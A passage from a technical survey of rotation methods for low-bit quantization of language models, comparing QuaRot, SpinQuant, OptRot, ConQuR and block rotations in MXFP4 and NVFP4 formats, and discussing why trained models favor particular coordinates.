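| None (plain Hadamard) | K²L²/d | always |
| Random | (2KL²/d) · (ln 2d + ln 1/δ) | with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Best of N random draws | (2KL²/d) · (ln 2d + (ln 1/δ)/N) | with probability at least 1 − δ |

With a plain Hadamard matrix, all K outliers may add up in the same output coordinate. Random signs make them partly cancel, so the bound grows with K instead of K².

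The logarithms matter at realistic sizes, though. For d = 4,096 and δ = 5%, the second bound is about 24KL²/d. The first bound holds for any choice of signs, so random signs improve the guarantee only if there are more than about 24 outlier coordinates. Sun and colleagues counted 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model. Drawing signs repeatedly helps even less. Ten draws lower the bound by 22%, and unlimited draws lower it by 25%.

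Narita and Sato found similarly modest gains on Llama 3 8B. They rounded the weights with GPTAQ, a variant of GPTQ that also compensates for errors in the activations. QuaRot, whose online transforms use plain Hadamard matrices, had a perplexity of 7.45 at W4A4KV4. Adding random signs to those transforms lowered it to 7.30. Selecting the best of ten sign patterns without changing the online transforms lowered it only from 7.45 to 7.40.

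A third change, rescaling the coordinates of the feed-forward hidden vector before its Hadamard transform, gave 7.32. Each coordinate's scaling factor depends on the lengths of its column of activations and of the matching weights. The earlier method SmoothRot uses their largest values instead and gave 7.57, worse than QuaRot. The difference makes sense for ordinary activations, because the size of the largest entry after a Hadamard rotation depends mainly on the vector's length.

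All three changes together gave 7.20, compared with 7.33 for SpinQuant's trained rotations with the same weight rounding. SpinQuant's average task accuracy was slightly higher, at 68.4% compared with 68.1%, and QuaRot's was 65.7%. So on this model, these changes to QuaRot, which take little compute, worked about as well as gradient training.

### OptRot: training on the weights

Several newer methods train the fused rotations on simpler objectives than SpinQuant's. Each objective amounts to a hypothesis about what makes a rotation good.

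*OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) learns rotations by minimizing the sum of the fourth powers of all the rotated weights. Since rotation doesn't change the sum of squares, a lower sum of fourth powers means a matrix has fewer extreme weights relative to its typical ones. The objective approximates QuIP's incoherence, which is hard to optimize because it depends only on the largest weight. OptRot needs no calibration text, doesn't round anything during training, and works almost as well when it uses only the 50 matrices with the highest loss.

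With 4-bit weights rounded by GPTQ and everything else at 16 bits, it had the lowest WikiText-2 perplexity of these methods:

| Model | 16 bits | No rotation | QuaRot | SpinQuant | OptRot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.76 | 13.86 | 10.79 | 10.73 | 10.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.81 | 11.78 | 8.36 | 8.37 | 8.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.24 | 7.47 | 6.72 | 6.71 | 6.64 |

Most of the benefit comes from rotating at all. On the 8B model, QuaRot's Hadamard rotation lowers perplexity by 0.75, and OptRot lowers it by another 0.08. With 8-bit activations, the two rotations give nearly the same perplexity (6.72 for QuaRot and 6.65 for OptRot).

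With 4-bit activations, the ranking reverses: OptRot does worse than SpinQuant and often worse than QuaRot. Gadhikar and colleagues suspect that activation outliers dominate at this precision, and that fitting the rotation to the weights makes the activations harder to round. The same fused rotation acts on both weights and activations, so it can't suit both perfectly.

Small changes to the objective can also matter. One variant takes the square root of each matrix's sum before adding across matrices. It gave the best data-free perplexity on the 1B model, 10.59, but raised the 8B model's perplexity to 8.37, which is worse than with no rotation.

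Another version, OptRot+, also uses the Hessian that GPTQ computes from calibration text. The quantized model's predictions stayed slightly closer to the original model's, but the Hessian's incoherence was nearly identical for every rotation tested. Gadhikar and colleagues therefore suggest that the Hessian helps only by showing which layers matter most.

### Training on the activations

KurTail and DartQuant, which Gadhikar and colleagues describe briefly, fit the rotation to the activations and aim to spread the activation values evenly. KurTail is based on kurtosis, and DartQuant uses the Whip loss. Entries spread uniformly between −M and M have a crest factor of √3, or about 1.7, and a kurtosis of 1.8. By the formula, a uniform spread would reduce the relative error to 0.5%, from 2.5% for a Gaussian.

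*ConQuR* (2026) aims for an even flatter vector, in which all entries have the same absolute value. If one scales every token to length 1, such vectors are the corners of a hypercube inside the unit sphere, and each coordinate is 1/√d or −1/√d. ConQuR finds the corner nearest to each rotated token, which has the same signs as the token, and then solves the Procrustes problem to bring the tokens closer to their corners. The squared distance from a rotated token y to its corner is

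2 − (2/√d) · (|y₁| + … + |y_d|)

so the method maximizes the sum of the absolute entries. This sum is largest when all entries are equally large.

Take the tokens (7, 1) and (3, 3) from the earlier example. Their nearest corner is the same because all their entries are positive. Since (3, 3) already points to that corner and (7, 1) is 37 degrees away, the best compromise is to rotate both by half that angle. They become about (6.3, 3.2) and (1.9, 3.8), and their crest factors change from 1.4 and 1 to 1.26 each. The sum of absolute entries, after scaling each token to length 1, rises from 2.55 to 2.68, but the sum of the squared crest factors also rises, from 2.96 to 3.2. ConQuR's objective is therefore only a proxy for the rounding error, although both are best when every token is at a corner.

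Rounding errors in early layers change the activations in later ones. ConQuR therefore rounds activations while it fits the rotations, and updates the rotations after each small batch of text. On Llama 3 8B at W4A4KV4, this gave an average perplexity of 10.81 over three datasets, compared with 10.88 when it fitted the rotations to unrounded activations.

Fitting Llama 2 7B took 25 minutes on one A6000 GPU. DartQuant took 9 minutes but had to store about 193 GB of activations. SpinQuant took 32 GPU-hours in ConQuR's tests, but *SpectrumQuant* measured 0.41 GPU-hours for the same model and type of GPU, so the size of the time saving is uncertain.

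### Five methods on the same models

ConQuR has the broadest comparison, testing five methods with the same calibration text and GPTQ for the weights. The table shows average accuracy on nine tasks at W4A4KV4, with perplexity in brackets. The perplexities are averages over WikiText-2, the Penn Treebank (newspaper text) and C4, so they aren't comparable with the WikiText-2 figures above.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
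| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 16 bits | 61.2% (16.9) | 64.3% (20.9) | 61.4% (10.9) | 66.0% (8.9) | 72.7% (6.2) |
| QuaRot | 57.5% (21.1) | 62.2% (25.2) | 55.8% (14.2) | 60.8% (11.3) | 57.6% (13.5) |
| DFRot | 57.8% (19.2) | 62.3% (23.6) | 54.7% (14.2) | 60.9% (11.2) | 59.6% (12.0) |
| SpinQuant | 57.6% (20.7) | 61.6% (24.1) | 55.4% (14.0) | 61.0% (11.3) | 65.5% (9.1) |
| DartQuant | 58.0% (19.6) | 61.9% (24.6) | 55.8% (13.9) | 61.2% (11.0) | 67.6% (8.5) |
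| ConQuR | 57.9% (18.6) | 62.2% (23.1) | 55.8% (13.7) | 61.7% (10.8) | 68.1% (8.5) |

On the first four models, no method beats QuaRot's random Hadamard rotation by more than 0.9 percentage points in accuracy. The differences in perplexity are clearer and mostly favor ConQuR. On Llama 3 70B, DartQuant and ConQuR gain at least 10 points over QuaRot, while DFRot gains only 2. If massive activations were the main problem in that model, DFRot should have done better, since it gives them the most weight.

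Like the reruns in *SpectrumQuant*, these results favor training on the activations over training on the whole model's loss. ConQuR's experiments also measured activation rounding error in three models, and ConQuR had the lowest error in every layer, followed by DartQuant. These comparisons don't show whether even spreading or corner alignment is the better target, because the two methods also differ in how they collect activations and update the rotation.

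### How much is left for training to recover

Jokar argues that a Hadamard rotation, which requires no data, already comes close to the flattest result possible. If so, training can improve on it only slightly. The drop in crest factor from 64 for a single spike to about 4 supports this argument. But the ideal is 1, and by the formula a Gaussian vector still has 14 times the squared crest factor of a flat one, which makes the argument less convincing.

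Whether training can close that gap depends on how many token vectors one rotation can flatten at once. In Llama 2 7B, the shared rotation has 8.4 million free parameters. A single passage of 2,048 tokens produces 131,072 vectors at the inputs of the model's 64 blocks. Together they have 537 million entries, or 64 for each free parameter. Unless the vectors have much in common, no rotation can make them all nearly flat.

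ConQuR's measurements on this model suggest that partial flattening is possible. They use the normalized participation ratio, which is roughly the fraction of coordinates that carry the signal:

(y₁² + … + y_d²)² / (d · (y₁⁴ + … + y_d⁴))

For a vector with mean zero, this score is 1 divided by the kurtosis, so a Gaussian vector scores 1/3 and one whose entries all have the same magnitude scores 1. Most activations scored near 0 before rotation and near 0.3 after a Hadamard rotation, as expected for Gaussian entries. ConQuR's rotations raised the scores further, to above 0.6 for some activations.

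Training the rotation usually recovered little of the accuracy that QuaRot had lost. The best trained rotation for each model in the table recovered between 1% and 16% of that loss on the first four models, but 70% on Llama 3 70B.

Other experiments partly support the idea that training helps more on Llama 3. SpinQuant's accuracy advantage over QuaRot on Llama 3 8B was 0.1 points in ConQuR's tests, 1.7 in *SpectrumQuant*'s and 2.7 in Narita and Sato's. On Llama 2 7B, it was between −0.5 and 0.2 in the same three comparisons. Narita and Sato suggest that models may differ because their persistent outliers differ in number and size. But the pattern doesn't hold for every Llama 3 model and method, since the gain on Llama 3.2 3B in the table is small.

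The large gain on Llama 3 70B depends partly on how poorly QuaRot performs. In Xiang and Zhang's tests, which use a slightly different set of nine tasks, QuaRot lost 5.5 points on this model instead of 15, and DFRot recovered 1.3 of those 5.5 points.

In addition to rotating, OSTQuant trains scaling factors for individual coordinates and optimizes the quantized model's predictions to match the original's. Xiang and Zhang list its published results next to their own QuaRot runs at W4A4KV4. By these numbers, OSTQuant recovered 54% of the accuracy that QuaRot lost on Llama 2 7B, 59% on Llama 3 8B and 62% on Llama 3 70B. This comparison is less reliable than ConQuR's because the OSTQuant and QuaRot numbers come from different experiments. One of the published SpinQuant results in the same table also looks wrong, because Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 6.78 with a 16-bit cache but a better 5.96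 with a 4-bit one.

Still, scaling might in theory reduce errors that rotation can't. Jokar cites a 2026 result by Federici and colleagues showing that, if little clipping occurs and rounding errors are uncorrelated, a layer's relative error depends on how evenly the entries of its weights and activations are spread and on how well the dominant directions of the weights match those of the activations. A rotation turns weights and activations together, so it can improve only the spread, while scaling individual coordinates can change both the spread and the match.

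## Where rotation helps little or does harm

QuaRot and SpinQuant give each token one step size, and researchers usually judge them by perplexity. With a different rounding scheme or measure, rotation can help less or even do harm. Newer number formats give each small block of values its own scale, and a full rotation can then increase the rounding error. The objective used to choose the rotation also matters. Rotations trained to lower perplexity can do worse on retrieval tests, and in some vision models, rotations trained on the task itself did worse than random ones.

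### MXFP4 and NVFP4

Recent NVIDIA and AMD chips multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers in small blocks. Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, give the rules for the two main formats. In both, every number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these, times a scale that the whole block shares. The formats differ in the blocks and the scale:

- **MXFP4** uses blocks of 32 numbers, and the scale is a power of two. If M is the largest absolute value in the block, the scale is 2^(⌊log₂ M⌋ − 2), which puts M between 4 and 8 times the scale.
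- **NVFP4** uses blocks of 16 numbers. The scale is M/6, rounded to an 8-bit floating-point number. (Another scale, for the whole matrix, keeps these numbers in range.)

Including the scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

The example below applies MXFP4's rule to four numbers, in blocks of two instead of 32. The full rotation multiplies all four numbers by a 4×4 Hadamard matrix, and the block rotation multiplies each block by a 2×2 Hadamard matrix.

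| | Block 1 | Block 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (24, 0.5) | (2, 1) |
| Rounded without rotation | (24, 0) | (2, 1) |
| After full rotation | (13.75, 12.25) | (10.75, 11.25) |
| Rounded | (12, 12) | (12, 12) |
| Rotated back | (24, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After block rotation | (17.3, 16.6) | (2.1, 0.7) |
| Rounded | (16, 16) | (2, 0.75) |
| Rotated back | (22.6, 0) | (1.9, 0.9) |

Without rotation, the outlier causes its neighbor to round to zero, but quantization leaves the second block unchanged because that block has its own scale. The full rotation spreads the outlier over both blocks, so all four entries round to 12, and rotating back recovers only the outlier. The block rotation keeps the outlier out of the second block.

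Block rotation looks worse than no rotation here only because the outlier, 24, lies exactly on a level. If the outlier were 31, the scale would still be 4 and the highest level 24, so MXFP4 would cut the outlier to 24. With block rotation it would come back as 33.9, a smaller error. NVFP4 needs block rotation less, because its scale would be 5 (ignoring the scale for the whole matrix) and 31 would become 30.

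### Accuracy with and without rotation

Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, tested both formats on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 4-bit weights and activations. The table gives average accuracy on four tests as a percentage of the 16-bit model's:

| Method | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round-to-nearest | 87.8% | 94.7% |
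| Round-to-nearest with block rotation | 89.3% | 93.8% |
| QuaRot | 79.7% | 93.8% |
| SpinQuant | 88.0% | 93.4% |
| GPTQ | 89.5% | 95.9% |
| MR-GPTQ | 93.3% | 96.1% |

In MXFP4, QuaRot's full rotations did much worse than round-to-nearest. On grade-school math problems, the model scored 85.1% at 16 bits, 67.9% with round-to-nearest and 56.9% with QuaRot. In NVFP4, every kind of rotation made round-to-nearest slightly worse. MR-GPTQ, the method Egiazarian and colleagues propose, combines block rotations with GPTQ, but it also tunes the scales and changes the order in which GPTQ rounds the columns, so rotation accounts for only part of its lead.

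They explain the difference between formats with a simple model. Before rotation, weights and activations roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. After rotation they are roughly Gaussian. When blocks are small, most contain no extreme value, so their scales are small and the Laplace numbers round more accurately. Larger blocks are more likely to contain an extreme value, which sends more of the other entries to zero. For large blocks of G numbers, the share of the signal that survives shrinks in proportion to

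(log G)² · G^(−δ) for Laplace numbers and √(log G) · G^(−δ²) for Gaussian numbers

where δ is half the smallest positive level divided by the largest, or 1/24 for these formats. Since δ² is smaller than δ, Gaussian numbers lose their signal more slowly, and rotation wins once blocks are large enough.

Rotation can also add error to the largest entry in a block. Without rotation, when the scale is exactly M/6, where M is that entry's magnitude, the entry lands on the highest level and has no error. Rotation spreads the error evenly over the block, including its largest entry. This can hurt NVFP4 more than MXFP4, whose coarse scale already represents large entries poorly.

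Rotation can still help when blocks are small. Egiazarian and colleagues also tested a format with NVFP4's blocks and scales but evenly spaced integer levels, and block rotation raised its accuracy from 95.2% to 96.0% of the original model's.

### Results across six models

Frumkin and colleagues ran a broader test on six Llama and Qwen models. They combined four choices of rotation (none, blocks of 16, blocks of 32, and full) with three rounding methods: round-to-nearest, GPTQ, and Qronos, which extends GPTQ to also correct for errors in earlier layers. On average over five tasks, rotating blocks of 32 raised accuracy by 1.17 percentage points in MXFP4 and lowered it by 0.45 in NVFP4. The paper's breakdown by rounding method gives smaller MXFP4 gains, between 0.44 and about 1.1 points. In NVFP4, rotation lowered average accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of block size and rounding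 method and raised it by 0.10 points in the other.

These averages do not reliably predict what works best for an individual model. The best NVFP4 recipe included some form of rotation for four of the six models, and the best MXFP4 recipe for Qwen3-8B used a full rotation.

In these tests, full rotation also raised average accuracy in MXFP4, but less than block rotation did. This conflicts with the collapse that Egiazarian and colleagues saw with QuaRot. Jokar also describes the gap between full and block rotation in MXFP4 as unexplained.

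Choosing the scale more carefully can fix some of the same errors as rotation. Frumkin and colleagues double MXFP4's scale when the largest entry is at least 7 times the scale, so that an outlier of 31 becomes 32 instead of 24. Doing this for the weights raised average accuracy by 0.25 points without rotation but by almost nothing after rotation in blocks of 16.

### Why full rotation hurts MXFP4

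*Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) explains the collapse in the most detail. In a sample of activations from Llama 3 8B, a full rotation removed nearly all the values above 3, which had made up about 1% of the total. But it raised the share of values above 1.5 from about 5% to 11%, and the largest entry grew substantially in more than 70% of the blocks without outliers. Those blocks far outnumber the blocks with outliers, so their extra error outweighs the improvement in the others. Measurements on several models confirmed that full rotation increases the error of blocks without outliers.

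The paper's remedy, BRQ, rotates each block of 32 separately, which avoids over 80% of the growth in the affected blocks. These are the WikiText-2 perplexities with MXFP4 weights and activations:

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 16 bits | 9.75 | 7.81 | 6.14 | 5.25 |
| Round-to-nearest | 15.91 | 10.27 | 8.23 | 6.56 |
| QuaRot with round-to-nearest | 17.86 | 13.36 | 9.56 | 6.65 |
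| GPTQ | 13.35 | 9.50 | 7.68 | 6.00 |
| QuaRot with GPTQ | 12.78 | 9.92 | 7.68 | 5.73 |
| SpinQuant | 12.72 | 9.85 | 7.62 | 5.68 |
| BRQ, random block rotations with GPTQ | 11.95 | 9.41 | 7.14 | 5.59 |
| BRQ with trained block rotations | 11.93 | 9.08 | 7.13 | 5.57 |

With round-to-nearest quantization, full rotation raised the perplexity of every model, most of all Llama 2 7B, from 7.08 to 13.09. With GPTQ, full rotation helped two of the four models, hurt one and left one unchanged, so GPTQ seems to offset much of the harm. Block rotation was better than full rotation on all four, even when SpinQuant had trained the full rotation. Training the block rotations improved perplexity noticeably only on the 3B model.

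Rotation worked best in blocks of 32, the same block size MXFP4 uses. Larger rotations spread outliers into other blocks, and smaller ones spread each outlier over too few coordinates.

### Evening out the blocks with PeRQ

Block rotations are also attractive for ordinary 4-bit integers, because they reduce the cost of online transforms. But they can fail when several large entries share a block. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* derives the limit. Since a Hadamard rotation only adds and subtracts entries before rescaling, no entry of a rotated block of b entries can exceed

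(|x₁| + … + |x_b|) / √b

in absolute value, and the block with the largest sum of absolute values sets the bound for the whole vector.

Rotating the blocks (8, 8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) with the normalized 4×4 Hadamard matrix gives (8, 0, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), so the largest entry is still 8. Moving one 8 to the other block before rotating makes both blocks (8, 0, 0, 0), and the same rotation then turns all eight entries into 4.

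The paper's method, PeRQ, rearranges coordinates among blocks before rotating. It measures each coordinate's average absolute value on calibration text. Then, from largest to smallest, it places each coordinate in the block with the smallest total so far that still has room. For Llama 3 8B this takes less than two minutes.

PeRQ reorders the hidden units of the feed-forward block just before the online rotation. This adds no computation at run time, because the columns of W_gate and W_up and the rows of W_down can store the new order.

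The earlier method DuQuant instead assigns coordinates to blocks in a zigzag order. In a test that recomputed the order for every token, PeRQ's rule reduced 4-bit rounding error by 38% to 41% on average, compared with 21% to 36% for the zigzag.

The following perplexities are for Llama 3 models with 4-bit integer weights and activations. Only the online rotation works in blocks, and the fused rotations are full-size.

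| Block size | 1B, original order | 1B, PeRQ | 8B, original order | 8B, PeRQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 35.8 | 18.2 | 32.0 | 9.5 |
| 256 | 18.9 | 15.9 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| 512 | 17.5 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Full | 16.1 | 16.1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Reordering removes most of the damage from very small blocks, and with blocks of 256 it matches or slightly beats the full rotation.

The number format matters more than any of these refinements. With BRQ, whose fused rotations also work in blocks of 32, the 8B model had a perplexity of 7.4 in MXFP4 and about 7,000 with 4-bit integers. PeRQ with untrained rotations reached 8.5 with integers, helped by both its full-size fused rotations and its reordering. In MXFP4 it only matched BRQ's 7.4, presumably because the format already limits each outlier's effect to its own block.

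### Models whose width has no ready-made Hadamard matrix

Some models get block rotations only because of their layer widths. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, checked 42 popular open models and found 10 with at least one width that QuaRot's code can't rotate whole. In Qwen3-4B, the feed-forward hidden vector has 9,728 entries, or 19 × 512, and the simplest workaround is to rotate 19 blocks of 512 separately.

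A block rotation doesn't reduce outliers enough when each token has only one step size. The crest factor of the rotated vector was 7.0, compared with 3.5 to 3.9 for vectors with a full rotation. A full rotation is possible here because the vector's width, 9,728, equals 76 × 128, and mathematicians have long known how to build a Hadamard matrix of size 76. Combining it with one of size 128 gives a full-width rotation, which takes about as long as the block rotation when the model processes at least 256 tokens at once.

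Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded only the activations to 4 bits and tested the model on TriviaQA questions, which it had to answer from memory. Accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points with the block rotation and by 6.0 with the full one, averaged over three random rotations. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, where block rotation already brought the crest factor down to 4.1, the full rotation made no measurable difference.

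### Lower perplexity, worse retrieval

Perplexity can overstate how well a trained rotation works. PeRQ's version with trained rotations lowered the perplexity of Qwen3 4B from 12.2 at 16 bits to 9.3 in MXFP4, but task accuracy fell from 50.9% to 50.5%. The rotations had probably adapted to the style of WikiText-2, which was used for both calibration and the perplexity test, and the paper suggests mild overfitting.

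Sathyanarayanan and Xu looked for abilities that perplexity doesn't capture. In their retrieval tests, the context contains 16 or 64 pairs of random tokens, and the model is given one token and must produce its partner. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict the answer from language patterns it learned in training.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu trained rotations in the style of SpinQuant on Qwen3-1.7B, using the quantized model's next-token loss on WikiText-2. One rotation served all inputs to the query, key, value, W_gate and W_up matrices, and another served all inputs to W_out. Both started from a Hadamard matrix R₀ and took the form R₀ exp(A − Aᵀ), which is orthogonal for any square matrix A, so they could use ordinary Adam instead of SpinQuant's Cayley method. The input to W_down kept its fixed Hadamard rotation. They trained for 400 steps and kept the version with the lowest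 perplexity on held-out text.

The results depend on clipping. A clipping ratio of 0.70 means that the rounding grid reaches only 70% of the way to a token's largest entry. Larger entries get cut off, and the others get a finer grid. At a ratio of 1, the rounding clips nothing. The table compares the trained rotations with the Hadamard rotations they started from, with changes in retrieval accuracy in percentage points:

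| Model | Clipping ratio | Perplexity, Hadamard | Perplexity, trained | Change with 16 pairs | Change with 64 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.70 | 10.86 | 10.62 | −3.6 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 11.99 | 12.12 | +2.9 | not reported |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 10.29 | 9.73 | −6.2 | −6.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 11.82 | 11.67 | −2.5 | not reported |

The clipping ratios of 0.70 and 0.60 gave the lowest perplexity with Hadamard rotations. At those ratios, training the rotation lowered both perplexity and retrieval accuracy in both models. Without clipping, training slightly raised the smaller model's perplexity and improved its retrieval. In all four cases, the rotation with the lower perplexity was worse at retrieval.

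The losses are large compared with the original scores. With Hadamard rotations and the tuned clipping ratios, the smaller model correctly answered about 38% of the 16-pair questions and 11% of the 64-pair questions, and the larger one about 49% and 20%. Training reduced the larger model's 64-pair accuracy by about a third.

Accuracy on questions answered from memory followed perplexity instead. On Qwen3-4B, the trained rotation raised TriviaQA accuracy by 2.6 points and left accuracy about the same on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. On Qwen3-1.7B, neither score changed measurably.

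Sathyanarayanan and Xu attribute the drop in retrieval to the training objective. Perplexity on ordinary text depends mostly on common patterns and little on looking things up in the context. Optimizing for perplexity alone can therefore make retrieval somewhat worse while slightly improving other predictions.

Tests with random tokens can miss differences that show up in natural text. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the block rotation in Qwen3-4B with the full-width one, without clipping, retrieval of random tokens barely changed, but retrieval of common English words in a "key: value" format rose from 61.9% to 71.5%. They report no results for the trained rotations on reading comprehension or long documents, so it isn't clear how much the loss matters on realistic tasks.

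### How far perplexity can be trusted

Perplexity is still useful for ranking quantization settings. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared 34 pairs of settings across four models, with both settings in a pair applied to the same model. In 33 pairs, the setting with the higher perplexity also lost more accuracy on questions answered from memory. The 16-pair retrieval test ranked only 27 of the 34 correctly.

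But perplexity understates the loss. With the best settings, rounding activations to 4 bits raised perplexity by 6% to 16% and lowered accuracy on these questions by 10% to 23%. The loss was largest for rare facts. Each model lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that none of the other three models gave, but only 6% to 19% of those that all three gave.

Perplexity can also understate the benefit of rotation. Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 14.98 with unrotated 6-bit activations and 14.19 with rotated 4-bit activations at a clipping ratio of 0.5. The difference is small, but the unrotated version scored 11.3 points lower on TriviaQA. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that without rotation, much of the error comes from small values that round to zero, which damages retrieval more than random noise of the same size. The other three models showed no such gap on question answering.

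### Vision models

The choice of objective also matters for models that classify images. *Rotation Symmetry in Vision Quantization* (2026) compares ways of training rotations on five architectures. DeiT-S, Swin-T and ViT-S are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image.

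Training rotations on the standard task loss, which rewards the quantized model for giving the correct label, made them worse than random rotations on the ViT-family models. This problem disappeared in all five architectures when the objective was either to match the original model's final output (knowledge distillation) or to minimize the squared error in each block's output. On the ViT-family models, the gain was only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points.

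On MobileNetV2, accuracy averaged over four random seeds rose from 18.79% with rotations trained on the task loss to 67.11% with rotations trained by distillation. This gain is weak evidence about transformers, because MobileNetV2 has a different architecture and the experiment rotated only its 1 × 1 convolutions, which mix the channels at each position in the image separately. Because the baseline also used trained rotations, the gain mostly reflects how badly the task loss worked as a training objective on this network.

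The paper concludes that the gain from rotation depends more on the choice of objective than on the rotational symmetry. One plausible reason is that any rounding error that pushes the training images toward their correct labels lowers a task loss, even if it makes the model worse on other images. Training to match the original model's outputs penalizes such errors.

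## What the methods show about how deeply basis alignment is built in

Rotation affects rounding because trained models put extreme values in particular coordinates. How much the models depend on those coordinates is a separate question, and it helps to keep three claims apart:

- The model's function needs the standard coordinates (the ones used in training), and in any others it would compute something else.
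- Learning needs them, so a model would train worse without them.
- Neither needs them, but ordinary training happens to produce weights that favor them.

Experiments on the residual stream refute the claim about function, mostly count against the claim about learning, and support the claim about weights. The findings differ for the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks.

### Anthropic's experiments

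The most direct test is still the one Elhage and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2023. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 stream coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 at least once over 128 passages of 1,024 tokens. This criterion is looser than Dettmers's. Kurtosis was far above 3 and fell to 3 under a random rotation, so this model's weights favor the standard coordinates.

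To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues then replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates, so nothing in the norm depends on the axes. The model performed as well as before, and the tails of its activations were just as heavy or slightly heavier.

Another possible cause of basis alignment was floating-point arithmetic, which loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes. A model might therefore benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. To test this, the weights of the trained model with the modified norm were rotated at random. The model had a loss of about 3.02 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 20. Rotation tended to raise the loss, but by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. The trained model therefore doesn't need its original coordinates, even for numerical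 precision.

To test whether learning depends on them, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. One model used the same rotation wherever a block reads from the stream and its transpose wherever a block writes to it. The other used a different rotation for every read and write. Neither change limits what a model can represent, because the neighboring weights could absorb any rotation.

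| Model | Performance | Kurtosis in the stream | Tails in the coordinates where blocks compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | baseline | far above 3 | heavy |
| One shared rotation | same | about 3 | about as heavy |
| Independent rotations | same | about 3 | slight, mainly in early layers |

The shared rotation is a weak test because the blocks undo it. If a block writes FRᵀ and every later block multiplies what it reads by R, the later blocks receive FRᵀR = F. Apart from floating-point error, the blocks and the optimizer work with the same numbers as in an ordinary model. Heavy tails therefore had to reappear inside the blocks, and the equal performance is evidence only about floating-point arithmetic.

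Independent rotations don't cancel, so a coordinate that one block writes to has no special relation to any coordinate that another block reads. Yet the loss curves differed only slightly early in training and came together within about a billion tokens, and the heavy tails almost disappeared. Elhage and colleagues concluded that one layer alone has only a small effect and that outliers build up when all layers work in the same coordinates.

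By elimination, they provisionally blamed the Adam optimizer, whose steps depend on the coordinate system. Singh explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) that Adam squares gradients entry by entry, which doesn't commute with rotation. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't affect Adam, but other rotations do. The steps of gradient descent and Muon rotate along with the weights.

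### Whether learning needs the coordinates

Later work on larger models supports Anthropic's result. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues set out to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model without outliers. They used Muon for most of the weights, gave each norm a single gain, and added trainable matrices next to the embedding and the head to spread out any extreme values there.

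After 100 billion tokens, the new model had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a model trained with Adam. The two models performed about equally well at 16 bits, averaging 41.4 and 41.5 on ten benchmarks. At W4A4KV4, the new model scored 37.5 and the Adam model 26.8. The new model took only about 2% longer to train, and outliers still hadn't appeared after a trillion tokens.

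Replacing Adam was not enough by itself, since four other versions trained with Muon had excess kurtosis between 67 and 1,575. Elhage and colleagues had found that giving the norm a single gain doesn't help either if the model is still trained with Adam. Possibly, the optimizer and the norm's gains can each produce alignment on their own.

*μnit Scaling* (2025), which describes a recipe for training in 8-bit floating point, gives another example. Its models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had no outliers in their block inputs, while standard models of the same sizes consistently did. The paper doesn't identify the mechanism.

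In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) inserted a fixed rotation halfway through a 12-layer, 125-million-parameter model before training it, so the surrounding weights had to adapt to the rotation. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models correctly predicted the last word of an average of 26.3% of passages in a standard test, with a range of 22.6% to 28.7%. Models without the rotation averaged 26.6%.

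Oskin also chose the coordinates in advance, by adding a loss term that encouraged the first half of the network to keep its signals uncorrelated in a randomly drawn basis. The seven models that trained successfully kept them uncorrelated in that basis, with perplexity 0.4 higher. These results exclude failed runs, and training was unstable in this setup. Four of nine runs failed even without any rotation.

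The main evidence on the other side comes from Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*. At each training step, they rotated the gradient, let Adam compute its update, and rotated the update back. Training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 was 16% slower when the rotation mixed all its parameters. Adam therefore benefits from something about the standard coordinates of the weights.

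That is not the same as benefiting from the residual stream's coordinates, because a rotation of all parameters mixes weights from different layers and hidden units, which no rotation of the stream does. Maes and colleagues also tried narrower rotations. One that mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron did no harm and slightly helped GPT-2. Rotating what a block reads from the stream mixes weights in this way, since it rotates each column of W_in separately.

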